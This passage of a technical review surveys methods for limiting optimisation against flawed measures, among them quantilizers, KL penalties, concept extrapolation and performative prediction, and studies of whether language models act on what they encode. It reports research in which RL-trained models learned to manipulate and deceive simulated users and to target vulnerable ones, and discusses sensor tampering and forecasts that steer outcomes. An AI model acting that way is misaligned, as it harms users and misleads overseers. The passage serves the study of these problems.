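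Pessimism also depends on the model's uncertainty tracking its errors. The models that Bastani and colleagues studied gave stable answers when retrained on resampled data, but those answers were wrong in the same direction each time, so disagreement between copies would have revealed little. In the vault, the predictor may be both certain and correct about the video, in which case a penalty on its uncertainty would not discourage tampering.

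Luo and colleagues object that such penalties distort the objective, and replace them with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from ones the model generated. Their adjusted reward is

log r + α log(P/P̂) + β log(π/π_c),

where r is the original reward, P and P̂ are the real and modelled probabilities of the transition, π_c is the policy that collected the data, and α and β are weights. The middle term lowers the reward for transitions that the model makes too likely. The last term rewards the policy for moving away from the old one, because they find that training on old data holds a policy back.

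### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more common approach pushes in the opposite direction. Let π₀ be a policy that the developer trusts, such as a model trained to copy people. The new policy π maximises

E_π[v̂(a)] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

which gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(v̂(a)/β).

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that developers use this kind of penalty when they train language models on human feedback. The formula multiplies a starting policy by a score, as conditioning on success does. Hubinger and colleagues consider training with a KL penalty one way to condition a language model.

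The KL penalty limits the average departure from π₀, but a few actions can still become far more likely. Suppose π₀ chooses equally among 100 actions, all with a true value of 0, and the model predicts 5 for one of them and 0 for the rest. With β = 1, the overrated action becomes about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as each of the others, and its probability rises from 1% to 60%. A larger β would prevent this but would also make the policy choose actions with a high true value less often.

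MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a method by Jessica Taylor that sets a hard limit instead. In quantilization, a program ranks the actions in a trusted distribution D by predicted value and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies D, and as q approaches zero it takes the action with the highest prediction among those D includes. Write Q for the resulting policy. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if every action has a hidden cost c(a) that is zero or more,

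E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ_a (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q.

If people doing a task cause hidden harm worth £20 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will cause at most £200 on average, whatever the harm consists of and however badly the model predicts it.

Quantilizers and KL penalties differ in how they limit rare actions. If the trusted policy takes an action once in a billion decisions, another policy could take it 20% of the time, otherwise behave like the trusted policy, and have a KL divergence of only about 3.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of up to 4.6, but it will take that action at most once in ten million decisions.

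Taylor also proved that no better guarantee is possible when the developer knows only the hidden cost's average under D. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, all the cost could fall on that action. Carey points out that the same problem affects systems that always take the single action with the best mix of predicted value and similarity to human behaviour. When the actions form a continuum, any one of them has zero probability under D, so the possible loss has no limit.

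The guarantee fails if actions can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100, for an average of 0. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats unbounded hidden effects in both directions as the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous system, because such a system's actions may have far-reaching consequences.

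Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed measure of success. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but its score depended on how far it leaned forward. The quantilizers were policies cloned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning scored highly but performed poorly at the real task, and the quantilizers performed better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments therefore support limited optimisation over unlimited optimisation, but only weakly support it over imitation.

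Developers who clone only the best demonstrations already use something close to quantilization. Its main drawback is that it limits originality. If people would propose a good plan only once in a million attempts, q must be about one in a million, which raises the bound on harm about a millionfold. The limit also has to apply to whole plans, because a program that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. According to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

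### Listing the rival concepts

Unlike these methods, Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation tries to find out which concept the developer meant. It starts from a case where the candidate concepts give different answers. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a set of images in which every smiling face carries the word "happy" and every other face the word "sad". A classifier can use either the expression or the word. If a system trained on these labels learns to change the text on the images it produces, it can earn its reward by writing "happy" across a frowning face.

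Armstrong wants the system to notice that two features it had treated as one can now vary separately. It should then generate several classifiers that fit the old labels but disagree on the new images, and find out which was intended. If C_1 to C_k are the candidates, each giving an action a score, one cautious way to use them before anybody has answered is to choose

max_a min_i C_i(a),

the action whose lowest score across the candidates is highest. A frowning face marked "happy" would score badly on expression, so the system would look for a smiling face with the right word. A person can then settle the matter by labelling a few of the images on which the candidates disagree.

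The list of candidates has to be manageable, but the training labels don't narrow it enough. In Armstrong's example, each training image shows either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to classify the images. Unlabelled images narrow the list. If they include a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits, but images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another would require a different distinction. The system must therefore still represent the features on which the candidates differ, which is one reason to preserve those features during fine-tuning.

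Armstrong strongly believes, but has not proved, that the approach can also deal with systems that pursue the measurement instead of the thing measured. If a system is given videos of happy people, the hypothesis "videos like these" will always fit the examples best, but "these people are happy" should fit almost as well, and much better than hypotheses about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, a developer can rule out the first and keep the second. However, one can construct cases where the method fails because there are too many candidate hypotheses and the consequences of choosing the wrong one are too serious.

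Asking people is easy for the faces because anyone can see both the expression and the word. In the vault, a person shown the video can't tell whether the diamond is real, so labelling more videos won't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. The person could still say that they care about the diamond, not the picture of it, but the developer would have to know which candidate tracks the diamond.

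## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

A search over actions finds errors that the model already makes, but a forecast can also become wrong, or come true, because somebody acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant may default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts are performative because they change which roads drivers take. The survival forecast that leads a cancer centre to withhold radiotherapy is also performative.

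Ordinary training assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results when people base their decisions on a model with parameters θ. In the earlier notation, D(θ) is the distribution under do(deploy θ). The framework assumes that a given model leads to the same distribution every time someone deploys it, so it leaves out effects that build up over time.

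Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on case z, and E for the average over cases. A model can then be the best in two different senses:

- θ is stable if E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ) ≤ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ′) for every other model θ′.
- θ is optimal if E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ) ≤ E_{z∼D(θ′)} ℓ(z; θ′) for every other model θ′.

A stable model predicts the outcomes that result from its own use at least as well as any other model would predict those same outcomes. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the outcomes that would result from its own use, so it may achieve that loss by making outcomes easier to predict.

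### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose a shop publishes a forecast f of the chance that it will run out of flour this week. A higher forecast leads more people to stock up, so the real chance is

q = 0.2 + 0.5f.

If the shop starts with a forecast of 0, it runs out in 20% of weeks, and retraining on those weeks gives a forecast of 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises the chance to 0.3, and further rounds give 0.35, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4. A forecast of 0.4 is stable because it leads to a 0.4 chance of running out.

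The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how far the forecast is from the real chance.

| Forecast | Real chance | Unpredictability of the event | Error of the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
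| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

*Calculated from the formula for q.*

The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24. A forecast of 0 is false, since the shop still runs out one week in five, but its expected error is only 0.20. Rewarding the model for realised accuracy would therefore train it to predict that the flour will never run out. The false forecast happens to be good for customers in this case, but it would still score better if the event were something people wanted.

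Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. This property depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reports that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Switching to another proper rule doesn't restore honesty. Under the logarithmic loss, the best-scoring forecast for the shop is about 0.18, and the real chance is then 0.29.

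In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that such cases are typical. Under mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For yes-or-no events and squared error, if raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the real chance by at most α points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most α/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, as in the shop, the error can be up to 25 percentage points, and in simulations they found cases that reach this limit.

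Special scoring rules only partly help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that remove the incentive in one model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired whenever α has a known limit. But under these rules, the penalty for a given misstatement must be exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might predict poorly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

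### When retraining settles

Some forecasts have no stable value. In a traffic version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, everybody avoids a road if the forecast probability of a jam is 50% or more, so there is no jam. If the probability is lower, everybody takes the road and there is a jam. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0% and 100%.

Their main theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

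ε < γ/β.

The constant ε measures how sensitive the world is to the model. If the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution of cases shifts by at most ε times that distance. The shift is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

The other two constants describe the loss. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the case changes, so with a small β, a change in the data changes the slope only slightly. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss can have. With a large γ, the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, and only a large change in the slope can move that minimum far.

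Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the shop, ε is 0.5. The slope of the squared error (y − f)² is 2(f − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the factor is 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.4, and the distance from it halves each round, starting at 0.4 and falling to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the real chance were 1 − f, ε and the factor would both be 1, and a forecast of 0.2 would lead to 0.8, then back to 0.2.

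Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Deep networks generally lack strong convexity, so the theorem is only a guide for them. The theorem also concerns retraining by a developer who ignores the model's influence. A developer could instead model how drivers will react to a prediction and allow for their reaction in advance, which means estimating the map D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this approach but adds that the details of a particular case often allow a more practical solution.

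A second theorem shows that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the case. The two models are therefore nearly the same when forecasts have little effect. If each point of the shop's forecast moved the real chance by a hundredth of a point instead of half a point, the honest and best-scoring forecasts would differ by at most 0.01. The gap matters mainly for forecasters with many readers or much authority.

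When the world is more sensitive, there may be several stable forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and in this example the real chance of a run is

q = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the real chance of a run would match it. Repeated retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60% and to 90% from any forecast above it, so the chance of a run may depend on the first forecast the newspaper publishes. Rewarding realised accuracy would be worse, because a forecast that a run is certain has the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, and publishing it raises the real chance to 94.6%.

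### Can a predictor become an agent this way?

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a common worry that scoring systems that only answer questions on their accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable. *Predictors as Agents* describes how this might happen unintentionally. In its example, a model in an AI laboratory learns to predict what a camera will record, and the staff consult its predictions. To predict well, the model must account for the effect of its own predictions and output ones that will still be correct after people have read them.

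More than one forecast may come true because people act on it. If Bob suspects Alice of plotting against him and reads a forecast that she will denounce him, he may spread rumours that lead her to do it. If the forecast is that she will support him, he may make peace with her, and she may then support him. The post argues that training would favour whichever future is easier to predict. A very capable model might find a prediction that made people behave in extremely predictable ways, with terrible results.

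The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the model predicts the quarrel 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30%. Each prediction comes true, so the new training data contain the two futures in the same proportions, and a model that fits the data will keep predicting them at those rates. If the reconciliation is easier to predict, the model will learn to predict its details better, but it won't predict a reconciliation more often. The author still expects a drift towards futures that are simpler for the model to learn, but does not expect the model to search for them.

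The shop's forecast shows why the method of training matters. As f rises, the expected squared error changes at a rate of

2(f − q) + 0.5(1 − 2f).

The first term comes from changing the forecast while the real chance stays the same, and the second comes from the forecast's effect on the real chance. Ordinary gradient training treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so its updates follow only the first term, which is zero at the honest forecast of 0.4. The two terms always sum to 0.1, so a method that follows both lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.

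Oesterheld and colleagues sort training methods by whether they reward forecasts for influencing the outcome as well as for accuracy. Gradient descent on the loss for each recorded outcome leads towards honest forecasts, even when the forecasts influenced the outcomes. Policy gradients, which try out forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, also reward influence on the outcome. So does a method that learns the average score of each possible forecast and picks the best. A search over training settings can have the same effect if it keeps the settings whose models scored best over a period of use, even when each model trains by ordinary gradient descent.

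This analysis covers what training rewards, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a trained model may still pursue some other objective in new situations. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* adds that a model may influence outcomes while finding a forecast that comes true, which could also have bad consequences.

### Hidden incentives in experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether changing the training method can make a learner start to exploit its influence on its inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause this shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

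In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. The model can therefore make a later prediction easy by making a larger error now. A model passes if it doesn't do this.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds one point to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect.

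Models trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning rates. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests. A learner whose earlier choices had made its present task easier scored well at the end of an interval, so the method copied it.

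Some populations failed even when the interval was a single step, so a longer time horizon was only part of the explanation. Krueger and colleagues looked for another cause by testing Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimates therefore mixed the effect of the current action with that of the previous one. This is the same confusion between observing an action and imposing it as in the pneumonia records. The failures depended on a particular starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

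The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners around several copies of the environment, so a learner that sacrifices reward to improve its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in both tests, and all the Q-learning runs passed, but populations of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

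A third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article each user would click, and the site used that prediction to choose which article to show. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner towards a single type. Learners from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate learners without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%.

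Context swapping did not help here, possibly because the copies of the site had become so different that each needed its own predictions. The simulation had the shifts built in, so it provides no evidence of how much real recommendation systems change their users. It does show that a developer can increase such changes by adding a tuning method, without changing the measure of success.

### Feedback that also rewards steering

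On-policy data, such as the padlock and tic-tac-toe models' own games, reduce context shift because they include the results of the model's own actions. A model playing a game is supposed to influence what happens next. But if people rely on a model for information, rewarding it for the consequences of its answers can teach it to influence them instead of informing them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everybody else. Someone checking average behaviour could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, it is uncertain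 how often real users would reward the same tactics.

Developers can avoid the reward for steering by training only on forecasts that nobody reads before the outcome is known. But this brings back context shift. If the shop runs out of flour in 20% of weeks when it publishes nothing, the model will learn to forecast 0.2, and publishing that forecast will raise the chance of running out to 0.3.

Another option is to let forecasts keep affecting outcomes but compare models on the same events. Suppose a company tests two forecasters in separate towns where shortages respond to forecasts as in the example. The first publishes 0.4 and the second 0.3. Their expected errors are 0.24 and 0.23, so the company will tend to keep the second, although the real chance in its town is 0.35. If the company scores both on the town that read the forecast of 0.4, the errors are 0.24 and 0.25, and the first,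 whose forecast matches the real chance there, does better. This comparison no longer rewards a model for making its own town more predictable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation called consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on the effects of a deployed prediction. The predictor can still estimate what would happen if somebody published a particular forecast. If several forecasts would each be accurate if published, separate software chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. In the newspaper's case, those criteria would have to include something besides accuracy, because forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be honest and both have an expected squared error of 0.09.

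## Do models act on what they can predict?

A language-model agent may correctly state that a wall blocks the way and then walk into it. Such a gap between what a model can predict and what it does could have at least three causes:

- The model never had a coherent concept. It predicted well by relying on shortcuts that work only in familiar cases.
- The model has the concept, but its choice of action does not depend on it.
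- The concept changed after the model learned it, for example during further training.

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone which cause is responsible, so they also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact, such as the agent's position, from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Researchers test whether the model uses it by editing the activations and checking whether the action changes. They also compare the model before and after training to see whether training altered the information.

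### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides. Each sequence contained a starting point, a destination and moves such as north or south-west. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some models on shortest routes and others on random walks.

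Nearly all the turns these models predicted were legal, meaning that a street led that way. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models had learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

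The researchers therefore used harder tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10. In another test, the researchers introduced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. The shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with 1% of its turns replaced, and 8% with 10% replaced. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. But when the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map.

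Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found the map in them. From the activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the network's representation of the taxi's position by subtracting the activation pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. Adding the pattern for a random intersection had this effect only 8% of the time.

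The random-walk model failed because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the pattern for the current one weakens when a ride has already lasted a long time and the destination is still far away. Another intersection's pattern can then become stronger, and the model takes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map, so this is a case of covariate shift. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position, the share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in their version of the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so weak patterns explain only part of the failures on detours.

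The evidence suggests that the shortest-route model, by contrast, never learned a usable map, although it did keep track of the direction of the destination. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard of accuracy, and editing the position worked reliably for 14.9% of them, compared with 94% in the random-walk model. The detour test detected a fault in both models but did not show that the faults were different. Probes combined with edits could distinguish a missing map from one that the model fails to use correctly.

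### Planetary orbits

A model may also learn a coherent concept that is not the one its developers expected. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

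F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

A program searched for the formula that best matched the model's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

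Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system, then see how it labels new inputs. For yes-or-no labels, the test asks how often the model gives

- the same label to two inputs that are in the same state, and
- different labels to two inputs that are in different states.

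In the board game Othello, the state is the position on the board. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on two measures where 1 is perfect, while the same kind of network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires.

In the taxi research, the random-walk model also represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, but it still distinguishes between them, so this tendency does not prove that a map is missing. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping makes the model more robust, because confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if the same turns are legal at both.

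*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the format of the data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the model had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have calculated the force. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. One given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). Another, given only the last two positions, encoded the force almost exactly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

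The model that fitted ellipses predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the one that used the force law, so a developer choosing by prediction error would keep it. But the force law, unlike an ellipse fitted to past positions, lets us predict where the planet would go if something pushed it. The best concept for predicting may therefore be the wrong one for choosing an intervention.

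The fine-tuning test shows that a model does not apply Newton's law to a new task, but it doesn't show whether the law was absent, present but unused, or damaged by the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used probes to measure what a network encodes, and their results make absence the most likely explanation for the original model. They did not edit the network's encoding of the force or the ellipse to check that its predictions depended on it.

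### The belief-action gap

The belief-action gap is the value an agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best action according to its own beliefs and preferences. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal on a 9 × 9 text grid, collecting a key to open a locked door on the way. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts, all on the same layout. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move before reasoning at each step.

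The measurement combines two estimates. Probes read the agent's position, and whether it has the key and the door is open, from the activations. This gives a probability q(s) for each possible state s. Inverse reinforcement learning then assigns each state a value g(s) so that the model's usual moves lead to states with high values. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, the gap is

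R = max_a′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))],

where E_q is the average over the states the agent might be in.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 if the agent is in the first cell and 0 if it is in the second. Moving up leads to a state worth 1 in either case. Moving right therefore averages 1.6 and moving up averages 1, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6. An agent that knew its exact cell could average 1.8. Okcu and colleagues count the extra 0.2 separately, as the value of knowing the state, because it comes from uncertainty rather than a poor choice.

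| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one cell off | 95.5% | 60.8% |

*The first two rows average over all decisions. The last two use states the probes had not trained on.*

The gap shrank by more than 40% after reasoning, even though the probes located the agent less accurately. A more accurate representation of the grid therefore does not explain why the actions became more consistent.

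The size of the gap is harder to interpret. On new states, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Values that describe the model's preferences badly can make a consistent move look inconsistent. Part of the decline may therefore come from better measurement, since the values fit the moves after reasoning better.

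A comparison on a different grid with four rooms gives stronger evidence that the model had information it did not use. The value model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the researchers trained it on the best moves instead of the model's actual moves. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the best move almost every time, but they predicted the model's actual moves poorly.

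The agent also walked into a wall three times even though the model, when questioned separately, correctly identified the way as blocked. Three cases are very few, and the question may have led the model to compute something it had not computed when choosing the move.

Okcu and colleagues next interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The model typically settled on its move about halfway through. At many of these points, they also asked it six questions about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes came with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. Of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers were correct. Most changes of move therefore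 did not follow from the model correcting or mistaking a fact covered by the questions.

Changing the written reasoning had a large effect on the model's choice. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 60% to 67% and its original move 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct reversed the choice every time when the eventual move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time. The model thus gave more weight to text that appeared to be its own than to the grid in the prompt, as it would under an auto-suggestive delusion.

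Editing activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at one layer for up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. But the researchers had picked this part of the network because it showed how settled the decision was, not because it showed which move the model favoured. Unlike Beckmann and colleagues with the taxi, they also didn't edit the agent's believed position. The weak results therefore don't show that beliefs have no influence on the choice.

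The study measures the model's beliefs and actions at the same decision, so its results can show whether the model lacks information or fails to use information it has. It examined one finished model, so its results cannot show whether some stage of training created the gap between beliefs and actions.

### The knowing-doing gap

A model can also work out the right action in writing and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using buttons whose average rewards were unknown. They told Gemma2 27B to write out a standard rule for choosing buttons, do the calculation and follow the result. The rule takes each button's average reward so far and adds a bonus, which is larger for buttons pressed less often.

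The model's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed the right button 21% of the time and the best-scoring button it had already tried 58% of the time. It failed mainly by avoiding untried buttons that its calculation favoured.

Here the answer was in the text just before the choice, so missing information can't be the cause. It is less clear from the experiment why the model ignored the answer. It may have done the calculation because the prompt asked for it, but chosen a button through a stronger tendency to repeat what had worked. When the test began by trying every button once, the model performed almost as well as the rule. This suggests that it could use the reward information it had and was mainly weak at exploring. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a smaller version of the model try more buttons. But they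 trained only the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and had measured the knowing-doing gap in the one with 27 billion.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a similar problem with new meanings defined in a prompt. Open-weight models encoded the meanings in their activations but had difficulty using them in simple tasks. Leading closed reasoning models did not use them reliably either. Because the meanings appear only in the prompt, no stage of training can have taught or altered them, so the most natural explanation is that the models fail to use them.

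### Strengthening a belief

Activation edits worked better in a study of factual questions. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", sometimes after a false claim that the answer was New York. They count an internal representation of either city as a belief, whether or not the model treats it as true, and the model's final answer as its action.

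To detect a belief, they copied activations into a separate prompt that made the model describe something, then checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. To strengthen the belief the model had not chosen, they took activations h′ that encoded it and added them to the current activations h at regular intervals during the reasoning:

h ← (h + αh′) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖.

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and the fraction restores the original length of h.

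In Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the edit moved the difference between the two answers' scores in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random noise and unrelated representations did not have a similar effect, so the content of the representation mattered.

This result is compatible with the weak effect of the edits in the grid study. Okcu and colleagues required a different move, while Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues counted any shift towards the intended answer as a success, even if the answer stayed the same. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also edited throughout the reasoning instead of only near its end. In their questions, the belief and the answer are the same words, so strengthening "New York" may simply make the model more likely to write "New York". In the grid, a belief that there is a wall to the left favours a move only when combined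 with a goal. The taxi edit is better evidence that a model can combine a belief with a goal, because the model chose a turn that suited both the new position and the destination.

The design can show that these representations have some connection to the answer, but not that a model will use a belief whenever it is relevant.

### Beliefs that change during a conversation

What a model encodes as true can change without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with known answers and found a direction in its activations that separated true answers from false ones. In one conversation, the user declared it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. After a few exchanges, the false answers scored as true along this direction.

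The direction might have been tracking what the model was supposed to say, so the researchers fitted a new one using opposite-day examples as well, so that it followed the facts under either instruction. The new direction still reversed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the assistant claimed spiritual powers. Scores reversed only for answers to questions related to the conversation, and stayed roughly the same for answers to basic science questions. Replaying a script written by another model produced similar changes, but a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

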